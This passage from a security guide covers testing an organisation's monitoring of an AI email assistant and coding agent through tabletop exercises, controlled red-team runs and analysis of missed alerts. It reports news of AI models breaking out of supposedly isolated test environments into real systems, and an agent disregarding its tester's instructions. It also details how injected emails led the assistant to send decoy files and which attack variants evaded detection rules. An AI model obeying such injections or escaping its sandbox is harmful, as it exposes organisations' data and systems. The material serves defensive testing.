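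Nothing happens during the second and third injects. Participants tend to find this uncomfortable, but the facilitator should not give them a hint. One analyst says that the files would have triggered an alert by now, and the note-taker records this as a claim about A3 and A4. The other analyst admits that the handover note would read "quiet day", even though the files have by then been outside the company for more than six hours.

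The customer's email arrives in a mailbox that two people in communications read. They would forward it to the customer's account manager, who might ask legal whether the contract page was genuine. None of them would think to call security. The facilitator notes this and passes the message to the security team anyway, because there is more to learn from the exercise.

The fifth inject is the mail server's record, which the facilitator hands over only when somebody names the right log and a search that would find the message. If nobody has done so by minute 50, the facilitator hands it over anyway, and the note-taker writes that the group needed help. At the example company, an analyst first suggests searching for the customer's name, which would find hundreds of ordinary messages. The engineer then suggests looking for anything the assistant had sent to new domains that week.

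The most important finding of the session is that the analysts cannot stop the assistant. The prediction table gives this job to the analyst on duty, and both analysts believed they could do it. However, the assistant's owner explains that the stop button appears only for system administrators, and there is only one administrator.

To answer the lawyer's request, the group has to separate what it knows from what it assumes. The assistant's log lists the files in Tuesday's message. To confirm that no other files were sent, the company would have to search every message the assistant has sent since the hidden instruction arrived. To identify files that the assistant opened but didn't send, it would need the document service's log, and nobody has checked whether that log contains file identifiers. The person from legal asks that any reply to the customer state which of these searches the company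 has completed.

The debrief starts at minute 72. The facilitator reveals the private sheet, and the group compares it with what people knew at each point. The group also goes through the version in which rule A4 works: an alert fires at 10:42, an analyst opens it by 10:57, and someone authorized to suspend the mail access does so by 11:12. The 26 files are still stolen, but the company learns of the theft on Tuesday morning, almost 23 hours before the customer's email, and can stop the assistant from sending anything else.

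### The list for the red team

Within a day or two, while people still remember what they meant, the note-taker turns the notes into a list. The example company's list has ten entries.

| Claim or gap | Result | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| The mail archive keeps the full text of outside mail, including hidden text | Confirmed on the spot | The mail administrator opened an old injected email |
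| The mail server log shows whom the assistant writes to | Confirmed on the spot | The administrator found a message from that morning |
| The assistant's log lists the emails it read in each conversation | Confirmed on the spot | The engineer opened a conversation from that morning |
| Rule A3 counts the confidential files that one conversation retrieves | For the red team | Nobody present could open the document service's log |
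| Rule A4 fires when the assistant sends a file to a new domain | For the red team | The rule exists, but nobody has seen it fire |
| An analyst opens an A4 alert within 15 minutes | For the red team | The two analysts disagreed about the night shift |
| An analyst can trace a sent message to the email that caused it within an hour | For the red team | The logs exist, but nobody has followed the whole chain |
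| The analyst on duty can't suspend the assistant's mail access | Certain gap | Give analysts the right before the test |
| Nobody checks whether the assistant has read an email that A1 flagged | Certain gap | Add the check to the procedure |
| Reports of leaked files don't get from the contact mailbox to security | Certain gap | Tell the people who read it whom to call |

The last three entries don't need a red team. The company fixes them first, because there is no point in testing a button that analysts don't have. The repairs then become claims to test, since an analyst who has been given the right to suspend the assistant may still not find the button during a night shift.

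The gaps also mean that the team's prediction of "contained" for step 4 was already wrong when the team recorded it in the prediction table. The team leaves the original entry in place and adds a dated correction.

The rest of the report can be short, covering who took part, the scenario, and the list, with a name and deadline beside each item. FEMA's programme has a separate stage in which the organisation tracks each corrective action until it is complete.

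### How a tabletop exercise goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to write a scenario that assumes the attack has been detected, because this makes for a livelier meeting. Had the example company opened with an A4 alert, its analysts would have spent the session on containment and found the missing button, but not the contact mailbox or the gap in the A1 procedure. To avoid this, a team can mark the source of every inject on the facilitator's sheet. If the source is a rule that nobody has seen fire, the team has to remove the inject or use a different source for it.

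When a system's owner is absent, the harm is harder to notice because other participants usually answer for them. At the example company, the department that runs the document service sent a deputy who didn't have access to its log. The deputy was sure that the log contained file identifiers because the maker's documentation lists them, but the security team already had that evidence before the exercise. Owners often miss exercises because of scheduling. In ITPro's *Simulating attacks*, a security director says that even two one-hour sessions can be hard to fit into people's calendars. If the owner of a system on the attack path can't come, it is better to move the date or leave the claims about that system unconfirmed than to accept a guess.

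Confident speakers cause a similar problem. When a senior engineer says that A4 will certainly fire, the others tend to agree, and a note-taker may record this as a consensus. The facilitator can ask everyone to write down a probability before anyone speaks. If the answers range from 30% to 95%, the group knows less than the engineer's tone suggested. The red-team test later makes it possible to score the answers with a standard formula:

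score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the person wrote down, and o is 1 if the alert fired and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who wrote 0.95 scores 0.0025 if the alert fires and about 0.90 if it doesn't. Someone who wrote 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. One result is weak evidence about a person's judgment, but after a dozen claims the company will have some idea whose confidence to trust.

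Some companies hold the exercise only because an auditor wants to see it. NIST's security rules require US federal agencies to exercise or test their response capabilities at least once a year, and Grance and colleagues accept meeting such a requirement as an additional objective, but it works badly as the only one. An auditor may ask for a date, an attendance list and a report, and a company can produce all three from an easy scenario. A consultant at FTI Consulting tells ITPro that exercises which are too generic, too easy or remote from the organisation's actual risks bring little benefit and soon lose the audience's interest. A KPMG consultant adds that without follow-up the exercise is a one-off event that leads to no improvement. One way to check whether exercises lead to improvement is to begin each session by reading out the open items from the previous one. If nobody can say what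 became of them, the company should close them before it holds another exercise.

### Whether tabletop exercises improve later performance

Practitioners generally believe that rehearsal helps people respond faster. The same FTI consultant says it builds "muscle memory", and the people ITPro interviewed recommend an exercise at least once a year, or every three to six months for inexperienced teams and after major changes. They may be right, but several of them work for firms that sell incident response services, so they have a reason to be optimistic.

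There is little research to check this against. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal and Čeleda, 2024) systematically reviews the academic literature and finds relatively few papers. It focuses mainly on tabletop exercises as a teaching method and calls for more work on how to assess what participants learn. Even good classroom results would not show whether a security team contains an attack sooner because it talked through one months earlier.

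It is hard to study whether tabletop exercises help companies respond faster to attacks. Most companies see few serious attacks, and the ones that hold regular exercises probably also have more staff and better tools, which could explain a faster response.

The example company's session was worth running whether or not the people who attended are quicker next time, because it found a missing permission, a procedure that stopped too early and a mailbox whose messages reached no one. Grance and colleagues make a similarly modest claim, that tabletop exercises are a cost-effective way to check that a plan would work.

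A company could run a small experiment to see whether the tabletop exercise helps its analysts respond faster. If it has two shifts of analysts, one can do the exercise before a red-team test and the other afterwards. Both shifts face the same attack, and the company compares how long each takes to open the alert and suspend the assistant. The shifts should swap order each time the experiment is repeated, in case one is faster regardless of the exercise.

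A single round would give almost no evidence that the exercise helped. If it made no difference and the shifts were equally fast, the shift that had done it would still be faster half the time. It would be faster in five rounds in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), but at one round a quarter, five rounds take more than a year. Analysts also remember earlier exercises and talk to colleagues on the other shift, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

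## Testing the paths with controlled attacks

Before the red team starts, the example company repairs the three definite gaps from the tabletop exercise, so analysts can suspend the assistant's mail access. The company needs an attack to test the remaining claims, such as that rules A3 and A4 fire and that an analyst opens an A4 alert within 15 minutes.

### Written permission and scope

Testers do many of the same things as criminals, so they need permission from someone entitled to give it. The example company's permission document states which systems and accounts the testers may attack, the dates of the test, which actions they must avoid, how much data they may open and who can stop the test. It also requires them to hand over a complete log of their actions, including failed attempts.

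The company can't authorize attacks on systems that belong to someone else. Path A runs through a rented model and path B through a supplier's service, so the company asks both suppliers for written consent. Attacking a supplier's system without consent can be illegal. Even a harmless injection may break the model supplier's terms or get the company's account blocked during the test.

The two sides can understand the limits differently, as they did in a dispute in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, HR and IT, and reached salary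 details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report weaknesses, and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral answers that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, Cathedral also says that it worked within the programme and informed the suppliers.

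Anthropic's programme had written rules, but they weren't enough. General rules for any researcher leave more room for argument than an agreement about one test. "The absolute minimum" could mean one salary record or a hundred, but an agreement can set a number after which the testers must stop and report. It can also settle whether a supplier's product is part of the target, which Anthropic could not have decided alone.

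The dispute also makes it hard to judge Anthropic's monitoring. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Calculating the share flagged would require a full list of what Cathedral did, which Anthropic says it didn't get. The 12-hour figure is also in doubt, because Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. That would mean the 12 hours cover only the part that worked.

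### Making the attack harmless

A test attack should leave the same traces as a real one without doing the damage. For path A, the team creates an account for a fictional employee, with a mailbox and access to only 26 decoy files. The decoys are labeled "confidential" because rule A3 counts only files with that label. Each also contains a canary token, a string of characters that occurs nowhere else, so the team can search for the string to find everywhere the file went. The test emails contain instructions for the assistant to send the decoys to an address the company controls.

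Rule A4 alerts only on new domains, so after the first run it would not alert on the test domain even if it were working correctly. The team therefore removes the test domain from the rule's list of known domains after each run.

For path B, the company issues an access token to the invented employee and gives it to the testers, so they don't have to steal one. For path C, the testers put a package in a private registry that only their test computers can reach. The package's code reads a planted key that gives no access to anything and sends it to a company address.

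The private registry matters because test attacks do escape. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests in supposedly isolated environments. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. This happened partly because the environment was connected to the internet, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

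UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* dates the activity to April and Anthropic's first notices to the affected organisations to 27 July. Two of the three organisations reportedly knew nothing about it until then. Three is a tiny sample, but the intrusions were real, and at least two sets of defenders apparently missed them for about three months. Anthropic missed them too, even though it had the transcripts. For that reason, the testers at the example company read their own logs after every run.

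Anthropic has since resumed testing under new rules. It blames the incidents partly on misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways their developer did not intend (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). In September it disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Careful configuration may not be enough to contain a model. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave its isolated environment and reach the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The example company checks before each run that its test computers can't reach the internet, and watches their outgoing connections during the run.

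Everyone involved also needs a stop signal. At the example company it is a phrase and a phone number, and anyone, including an analyst or a system's owner, can use it without giving a reason. The testers stop without being told if they come across real customer data, if a service slows down or if a real attack begins. A phone call can't stop a script or an agent, so the company must be able to halt them by disabling their accounts. The team tests this once before the first run.

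### Running the attack and scoring it

Before the first run, an engineer sends a message through every system on the path and notes how much the clocks used for the logs differ. When more than nine outside emails arrive each minute, a clock that is one minute off can lead an analyst to the wrong email. It would also distort any measurement against a 15-minute limit.

During the run, the testers write down the time of each action. Afterwards the team waits an hour, since some records arrive late, and copies the relevant records before they expire. Someone who wrote none of the rules then compares them with the prediction table. One run of path A looks like this:

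| Time | Step | What monitoring shows | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | The tester's email arrives | The email is in the archive, and A1 raises a low-priority alert after 40 seconds | Investigated | Alerted |
| 10:05:40 | The assistant reads it while summarising the morning's mail | The assistant's log holds the text it read | Recorded | Recorded |
| 10:06:05 | It searches the shared documents and retrieves 26 decoys | The document service's log holds the search, and A3 raises no alert | Investigated | Recorded |
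| 10:06:50 | It mails the decoys to the test address | A4 raises a high-priority alert after 45 seconds | Contained | Alerted |

The analysts knew about this run, so the team gives it no grade above "alerted". An analyst who is expecting an alert will open it quickly, so the response is weak evidence of what would happen on an ordinary day.

Cleaning up takes longer than people expect. The team deletes the test emails and decoys, cancels the token, removes the package and restores the list of known domains. It also clears the assistant's memory, because an instruction stored there could take effect weeks later. Finally, it labels the test emails and alerts in the logs so that the next count of injected emails excludes them. Otherwise, path A would look more common than it is.

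### Choosing the kind of test

Testing a single step takes the least effort. A tester asks the assistant to mail one decoy to a new domain and sees within minutes whether A4 fires. Single-step tests can also cover steps that a whole attack might never reach. But this test involves no injected email, so it can't show whether an analyst would trace the message back to one. It also can't show whether two minor alerts would look serious when they arrive together. The example company tests single steps first, to find rules that are plainly broken, and then runs whole paths.

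An announced test is much easier to learn from. In purple-team work, the analysts can compare the attack with its records and ask the attackers to repeat a step. An unannounced test is the only fair way to measure how fast analysts respond, but it takes up their working hours, and they may mistake a real attack that day for part of the test. One duty manager therefore knows about the test and can tell an analyst within minutes whether an event belongs to it.

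The company announces 18 of the 20 runs of path A and keeps the other two secret, one during the day and one at night. When an analyst is about to suspend the assistant, the duty manager stops them so that the 5,000 staff can keep using it, and the team records the time.

Testing on a copy of the system is safer than testing on the production system, but copies are a poor place to test monitoring because they often send their logs somewhere else or keep none. A new copy also lacks the list of every domain the company has written to, which rule A4 depends on. The company therefore tries each attack once on a copy, without scoring it, to make sure that it does no harm. It then does the scored runs on the production system, using the invented employee.

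Whether people or scripts should carry out the attack depends on how often the team wants to repeat it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* describes manual testing as slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. It also summarises lessons from red-teaming 100 generative AI products, where automation widened coverage but people remained essential. Scripts are best for repeating exactly the same attack after a repair, while people are better at inventing new attacks and noticing when a test has gone wrong.

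AI agents can do some of both. For *Can an AI Agent Run a Purple Team Exercise?*, the security company Permiso gave an agent built on OpenClaw a blog post about the criminal group Scattered Spider and access to a clean Amazon cloud account. The agent worked out the commands without scripts, and within minutes it had begun creating an administrator account, generating access keys and searching for stored credentials. Every technique raised an alert in Permiso's product.

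The alerts are weaker evidence than they seem because Permiso was testing its own product, only once, against an attack it knew well. The test account was clean, so it had no ordinary activity that could hide the attack. The agent also named its new user "LUCR-3-operator", after another name for the group, which a real intruder would be unlikely to do.

Permiso also reports that its agent kept using the employee's login after Permiso told it to carry on as the new user. On path B, a mistake like that would make a run worthless, because the attack consists of using someone else's token. The example company lets an agent draft variants of its attacks, but people approve them, and scripts and people carry them out.

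### What changes when the target contains a model

Unlike most software, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, because it usually chooses each token partly at random. The assistant may therefore obey an injected email in one run and ignore the same email in the next. The same review warns that attack success rates are specific to the session in which they were measured and may not be reproducible, and it suggests repeating the runs to get a rough value.

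A single run can easily mislead, because an assistant that obeys a certain email 30% of the time will look safe in 70% of single runs. Four runs give about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of seeing it obey at least once. The team also records the model's version and the assistant's settings, since a supplier's update midweek would mix two systems in one result.

Running the same email repeatedly shows how much the model's behaviour varies, but it shows very little about whether the detection rules would catch a different email. Suppose the rules always catch one version of the attack but catch another only half the time. If one team ran only the first version and another ran only the second, 20 times each, they would report detection rates of 100% and about 50%, and neither would learn that the rate depends on the version.

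Some evidence suggests that variants matter this much. The review cites research in which the performance of guardrails (filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model) varied drastically with the style of the attack. Variants should differ in ways that matter to monitoring, such as where the instruction sits in the email and how the assistant is to collect and send the files. Changing a few words is rarely enough. Variants should also suit the target. The review notes that a banking chatbot's success rate means little if the test questions have nothing to do with banking. For the same reason, the example company's test emails look like ordinary mail from suppliers.

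The assistant may also ignore the injected email. It then never searches for files or sends any, so the test gives no information about rules A3 and A4. Counting this as a success for monitoring would be a mistake, because there was nothing to detect. Rewording the email until the assistant follows it would also be a mistake, because that could take days and would test the model rather than the monitoring.

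The remedy is to do a second run that assumes the injection worked. A tester signs in as the invented employee and asks the assistant for the same search and the same message. If the assistant refuses, a script can make the tool calls from its account. The team then learns what monitoring would show if a future email succeeded. The only thing this run can't test is tracing the attack back to its source, because the log will correctly show that an employee gave the order.

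Attack success and detection have to be scored separately because attack success depends on the model and its filters, which a supplier can change overnight, while detection depends on the company's own records, rules and people.

A detection score is also useful only alongside a count of false alarms, because a rule that raised an alert on every message would catch every attack. The example company therefore lets staff use the assistant as usual during the test and counts the alerts on their messages. It adds some harmless tasks that resemble the attack, such as sending a contract to a new customer.

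### What the red-team tools can check

Several free tools automate part of this work. Most of them measure whether an attack succeeds, and few check whether anyone noticed.

MITRE has begun to build one for ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. The code lets a team choose which model to test. As of May 2026, MITRE still planned to release the code publicly, along with plugins for Caldera, its older platform for running ATT&CK techniques automatically on computers.

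*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, a broader tool from Tencent that divides an agent into four layers and tests each in a different way. It checks the servers and other software around the model against more than 1,400 rules about known vulnerabilities. A language model reads the code of connected tools and add-ons to look for flaws that no fixed rule describes. The tool tests a running agent by talking to it over several turns, with canary tokens to prove that a leak is real and stop rules to limit the cost. It tests the model itself by rewriting forbidden requests in at least 26 ways and counting how often the model complies.

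| Tool | What it can check | What it leaves to the security team |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's code for ATLAS | Whether a chatbot follows an injected instruction | Whether the injection raised an alert |
| Caldera | Whether a technique works on a given computer | Matching the commands it ran with alerts |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Whether a model or application gives in over one or many turns | Whether the application's logs and rules caught the exchange |
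| garak, from Nvidia | How often a model fails a large set of known attacks | Everything outside the model, including tool calls |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Known flaws, unsafe add-ons, and weak points in an agent or model | Whether defenders saw the scan or the attack |

Readers could miss this limit because Yang and colleagues use "detection" to mean finding weaknesses in an agent, while security teams usually take it to mean noticing an attack. AI-Infra-Guard reports each weakness with its severity, the evidence and a suggested repair. It also gives an overall security score, which could be excellent even if the company keeps no logs.

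The tools are still useful for testing monitoring if the team also checks whether each attack raised an alert. PyRIT, for instance, stores each prompt and reply with the time, and a short script can look up which alerts arrived in the minutes after each attempt. The team has to send the attacks through the assistant, though. If it points garak directly at the rented model, the prompts bypass the assistant's client software and don't appear in the company's logs. The team could then mistake the missing records for a monitoring failure, when the test never reached the assistant.

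For path C, Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious add-on can contain an injection aimed at a scanner that relies on a language model, so their tool treats everything it reads as untrusted. An agent that collects and scores test records needs the same protection, since those records include the injected emails.

### What the example company found

The company finished its 40 scored runs in five working days.

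| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored runs | 20 (5 variants, 4 runs each) | 10 | 10 |
| Runs in which the system let the attack through | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Runs that raised an alert | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Share that raised an alert | 90% | 60% | 10% |

On path A, the assistant obeyed the injected email in six of the 20 runs (30%), compared with the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured with injections from the public web. A higher rate was expected because the testers tailored their emails to this assistant. In the other 14 runs, the testers continued as if the injection had worked. All 20 runs left records, and 18 raised an alert.

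Both misses came from the same variant, which raised an alert in only two of its four runs. Rule A1 checks only the email, so it gave the same result in every run of a given variant. It flagged the other four variants every time but never flagged this one. Saying that A1 caught 16 of 20 attacks would therefore treat five separate results as twenty. Rule A3 never raised an alert, although the assistant retrieved more than 20 decoys in every run, so the doubt about the cell marked "assumed, never checked" was justified.

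Sorting the 20 runs by both scores shows why the team keeps them apart:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeyed the email | 5 | 1 |
| The assistant ignored it, and the testers continued | 13 | 1 |

Monitoring raised an alert in 18 of the 20 runs. A manager might prefer to report 19, counting the run in which the assistant ignored the email but monitoring raised no alert. The company can't rely on the assistant to ignore the email after the supplier's next update.

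The two unannounced runs measured how quickly the analysts responded. During the day, an analyst opened the A4 alert after 11 minutes and was ready to suspend the assistant's mail access 26 minutes after the files left, both within the limits. The assistant had obeyed the email in that run, and the analyst traced the message back to that email in 50 minutes, within the hour that the group had claimed in the tabletop exercise. At night, 48 minutes passed before anyone opened the alert. One run per shift is not enough to show how slow the night shift usually is, but the company can no longer assume that the night shift meets the 15-minute limit.

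In the same five days, staff used the assistant to send 700 ordinary messages with attachments to outsiders, and A4 raised an alert on seven of them, matching the team's estimate of 1%. Attacks accounted for 18 of A4's 25 alerts, but that 72% share is misleading because it depends on how many attacks the testers chose to run. In a normal week, nearly all of A4's alerts will be about harmless messages, and analysts will expect that when they open them.

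Path B involves no injection, so exact repeats would mostly have given the same result. The testers therefore varied where they connected from and how much they exported. The token was valid, so it opened the mail and documents in all ten runs. The team had predicted one alert for the unfamiliar address and another for the bulk export. Six runs raised at least one of these alerts, and four raised neither.

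On path C, the coding agent installed the package in eight runs, and a tester installed it by hand in the other two. The package's code sent out the planted key in all ten runs, but only one raised an alert. The company had rated this path the most damaging of the three. Before writing a new rule for it, the team has to find out which of the nine runs that raised no alert left a record.

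## Why attacks go unnoticed, and how to repair and retest

When a test attack raises no alert, as in nine of the ten runs on path C, the fault can be at any step between the attacker's action and the analyst's screen. Results from other companies suggest where to look first.

### What large sets of simulated attacks found

Several security companies simulate attacks on their customers' defences, or sell software for doing so, and publish the pooled results. Picus Security's dataset is by far the largest of three from 2026. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that it covers more than 338 million simulated attacks between January and June. Customers' systems recorded 58% of them and raised an alert on 14%. The year before, the figures were 54% and 14%, according to AAP's *Picus Security Finds 46% of Enterprise Passwords Vulnerable to Cracking*.

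Assuming every attack that raised an alert also left a record, 42 of every 100 attacks in 2026 left no record, 44 left a record but raised no alert, and 14 raised an alert. In 2025, the figures were 46, 40 and 14. Customers recorded a slightly larger share of attacks in 2026, but the share that raised an alert did not change.

Most companies run their detection rules in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs in one place and searches them. The Hacker News' *Why SIEM Rules Fail and How to Fix Them* (2025) attributes 50% of rule failures in the 2025 data to log collection, 24% to performance and 13% to wrong settings. Log collection fails when, for example, a system stops sending its logs or the SIEM merges similar events and loses details. Performance fails when rules search so much data, or search it so inefficiently, that the SIEM falls behind.

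In 2026, performance problems accounted for 49% of rule failures and log collection problems for 41%. Slow rules haven't necessarily become twice as common, because the total number of failures may also have changed. *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the 49% as a share of the problems found in rules, so it isn't the share of attacks that were missed.

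Customers ran the simulations on their production systems, so the results reflect real settings. But the customers chose what to simulate, and Picus sells the software that finds the gaps. The 14% alert rate may also overstate the problem, because many simulations are single actions, such as listing shared folders, and no company wants an alert for every one. If an intrusion takes eight steps and each has an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.86^8, or about 70%. The true chance is probably lower, since one missing log can hide several steps.

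Two smaller sets come from a consultancy and another software maker. *The Purple Perspective 2026* (Security Risk Advisors, 2026) covers purple-team exercises that the consultancy ran. The *2026 State of the Breach Report* (SafeBreach, 2026) covers simulations that the software maker's customers ran in 2025.

| Data | Size | Recorded | Raised an alert | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
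| Picus, 2025 | 160 million simulations | 54% | 14% | Simulation software |
| Picus, 2026 | 338 million simulations | 58% | 14% | Simulation software |
| Security Risk Advisors | 8,300 techniques tested in 160 exercises | 42% to 70%, for four techniques | 10% to 27%, for the same four | Purple-team exercises |
| SafeBreach | 1.8 million simulations | No separate figure | No separate figure | Simulation software |

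Bulk downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, closely resemble the last step of path B, so the figures for them are the most useful to the example company. Companies recorded 70% of these downloads and raised an alert on 24%.

SafeBreach counts an attack as "detected" if a system logged it, even if no alert followed, so its rates aren't comparable with the others. They are also hard to interpret on their own. In five of the seven campaigns it examines most closely, the blocked and missed shares add up to 100%, which would mean that no attack got through and was logged. SafeBreach also calls a Russian military intelligence campaign the hardest to detect, with 28% of actions missed, but reports 40% missed for two other campaigns.

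### Whether frequent testing improves detection

Security Risk Advisors found that organisations holding two to four purple-team exercises a year did "significantly better", though its announcement doesn't say how much better. It considers frequency more important than industry or budget. The firm has an interest in encouraging frequent exercises, because it advertises them in *What is a Purple Team Assessment?*, which recommends at least two a year, or four for companies that want more regular comparisons.

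Frequent testing could well improve detection, since a team that finds a broken rule can repair it. But, as with tabletop exercises, the companies that test most often may have more staff. Companies may also just get better at the test. The firm offers a shared test plan that it renews once a year, so a company that uses it four times can repair its detection of the listed techniques without getting better at detecting anything else. SafeBreach's claim that customers who repaired and retested improved rapidly has the same weakness, and SafeBreach gives no figures to support it.

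A fairer comparison would follow the same companies over time and score them on techniques they had never tested. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that testing helps when repairs follow, but there is no good evidence for any particular number of exercises a year.

### Measured detection rates for AI agents

The figures above mostly concern conventional attacks. SafeBreach's chapter on AI, for instance, is about malware that AI wrote. Only a few studies have measured how often monitoring detects attacks on AI agents, and nobody appears to have published a rate across many companies. Three studies from 2026 give rates for detectors that the researchers built themselves.

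| Study | Attacks that raised an alert | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ADR, at Uber | 28 of 42 (67%) | None in 260 harmless tasks |
| AgentSpy | 14 of the 18 that the agent carried out (78%) | None in the other 32 runs |
| AgentShield | 26% to 37% of attempts, depending on the model | None in 485 harmless runs |

Uber's system is the only one of the three with results from daily use. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes ten months of monitoring that grew to cover 7,200 computers. In the benchmark, the system's detection rate ranged from one in five for attacks that abused permissions to five in five for attacks that bypassed security controls. Of the live sessions the system sent to analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless, such as internal security tests, and 49% were false alarms. The live data give no detection rate because nobody knows how many attacks the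 system missed.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tried five attacks five times each. All four misses came from one attack, so the 78% depends heavily on the choice of attacks. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) put decoy tools and fake credentials where a hijacked agent would use them. Its rate looks low because the models ignored most of the attacks. Among attacks that succeeded, the system caught 117 of 129 on one commercial model and all 125 on another. The second figure needs caution because the paper also reports a test in which the same model obeyed none of 512 attacks.

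Test conditions can also make a detector look better than it is. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. For one of their own detectors, a seemingly good score meant about 12 false alerts for every real one when only 2% of sessions were attacks.

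### Diagnosing a missed attack

The example company asks six questions about every miss and stops at the first "no".

| Question | How to check | Repair | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the step run? | Look for its result, such as a file at the test address | Run the step again by hand | Red team |
| Did a system record it? | Open the log where the step happened | Turn on logging or add the missing field | Owner of that system |
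| Did the record reach the central store? | Search the store for the record's identifier and note when it arrived | Repair or speed up the forwarding | Engineers who run the store |
| Did a rule read it? | List the logs and fields each rule reads, and check that the rule finished its search | Write, extend or speed up a rule | Rule writers |
| Did the rule fire? | Run the rule by hand on the stored record | Change the condition or threshold | Rule writers |
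| Did anyone act? | Compare the times of the alert, the first look and the containment | Change staffing, permissions or procedure | Manager of the analysts |

Asking the questions in order saves work, because an answer means little until the earlier answers are all "yes". For example, Rassul and Rashid's low rate on attempts would look like a problem with the rules to anyone who hadn't asked whether the steps ran.

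A repair can also uncover another fault further along. While a system's owner adds a missing field, the rule writers can test their rule on a handmade record that contains it. They may find that the rule wouldn't have fired even with the field present.

The last question matters even when detection works. SpecterOps' *The Case for Practicing Response Before You Need It* (2026) describes clients who noticed traffic between the firm's red team and the computers the team had taken over. The clients took 24 to 48 hours to block the domain, and by then the red team had moved to a new one and carried on undetected. The delay was in the clients' process for blocking a domain, which better detection rules would not have sped up, so the repair was up to the people who ran that process.

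Acting quickly can also cause problems. Another SpecterOps client responded to suspicious traffic by blocking a whole cloud storage service, but had to reverse the block because it disrupted so much work. A company can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on a narrow action, such as suspending only the assistant's outgoing mail.

Often nobody acts because there are too many alerts. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, surveyed 1,450 security staff and found that organisations received an average of 2,992 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed (TechIntelPro, *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap*, 2026). At the example company, the 48-minute wait during the night run of path A is a small instance of the same problem, and a new rule would probably make it worse.

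### What went wrong on paths A, B and C

On path A, both runs without an alert used the variant that put the instruction in an attached document. The mail archive kept the document, but rule A1 checks only the text of the message, so no rule checked the instruction. Rule A4 checked the record of the outgoing message but didn't fire, because it checks for attachments and the assistant had pasted the confidential text into the message. In the variant's other two runs, the assistant attached the files and A4 fired.

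Rule A3 failed for a different reason. The document service recorded every search but not which files each search found, so A3 had nothing to count. Changing the rule would not fix this. The department that runs the service would need to change what the service records.

The four misses on path B had two causes. In three of them, the testers connected through a cloud provider that the company's own services also use and exported fewer documents than the rule's limit of 1,000 an hour. Both rules checked these records, but neither fired. A better rule would compare each token's activity with its own history, since 400 documents is a lot for a service that normally reads 40 a day. In the fourth, the export exceeded the limit, but the record arrived 70 minutes late and the rule searches only the past hour. The engineers can fix this by having the rule search by arrival time.

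Path C left almost no records. The company's monitoring software ignores the coding agent and every program it starts, because someone had worried that monitoring them would slow down developers' computers. In the eight runs where the agent installed the package, the only trace was the install command in the agent's log. Bühler and colleagues also note that an agent's log shows that it ran a script, but not which files the script read or which computers it contacted.

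In the two runs where a tester installed the package by hand, the software recorded the outgoing connection. One of these runs raised the path's only alert. The other raised none because the computer had stopped forwarding its log weeks earlier. A new rule would therefore have had no data to work with in any of the nine missed runs, and the prediction that the package's code would leave a record was wrong.

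The first repair is to monitor the agent. Bühler and colleagues timed agents with and without their monitoring tools on 12 tasks and found no significant slowdown, though with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. The company can time its own agents before and after the change.

Even a working alert would arrive after the keys had been stolen. Uber had the same problem with passwords and keys that staff pasted into prompts, and its sensor collects records only once an hour. Li and colleagues added a check that blocks such prompts before they reach the model. The example company could stop its coding agents from installing package versions less than a week old. It would still need the alert, because some poisoned packages go unnoticed for more than a week.

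### Repairs that fit only the test

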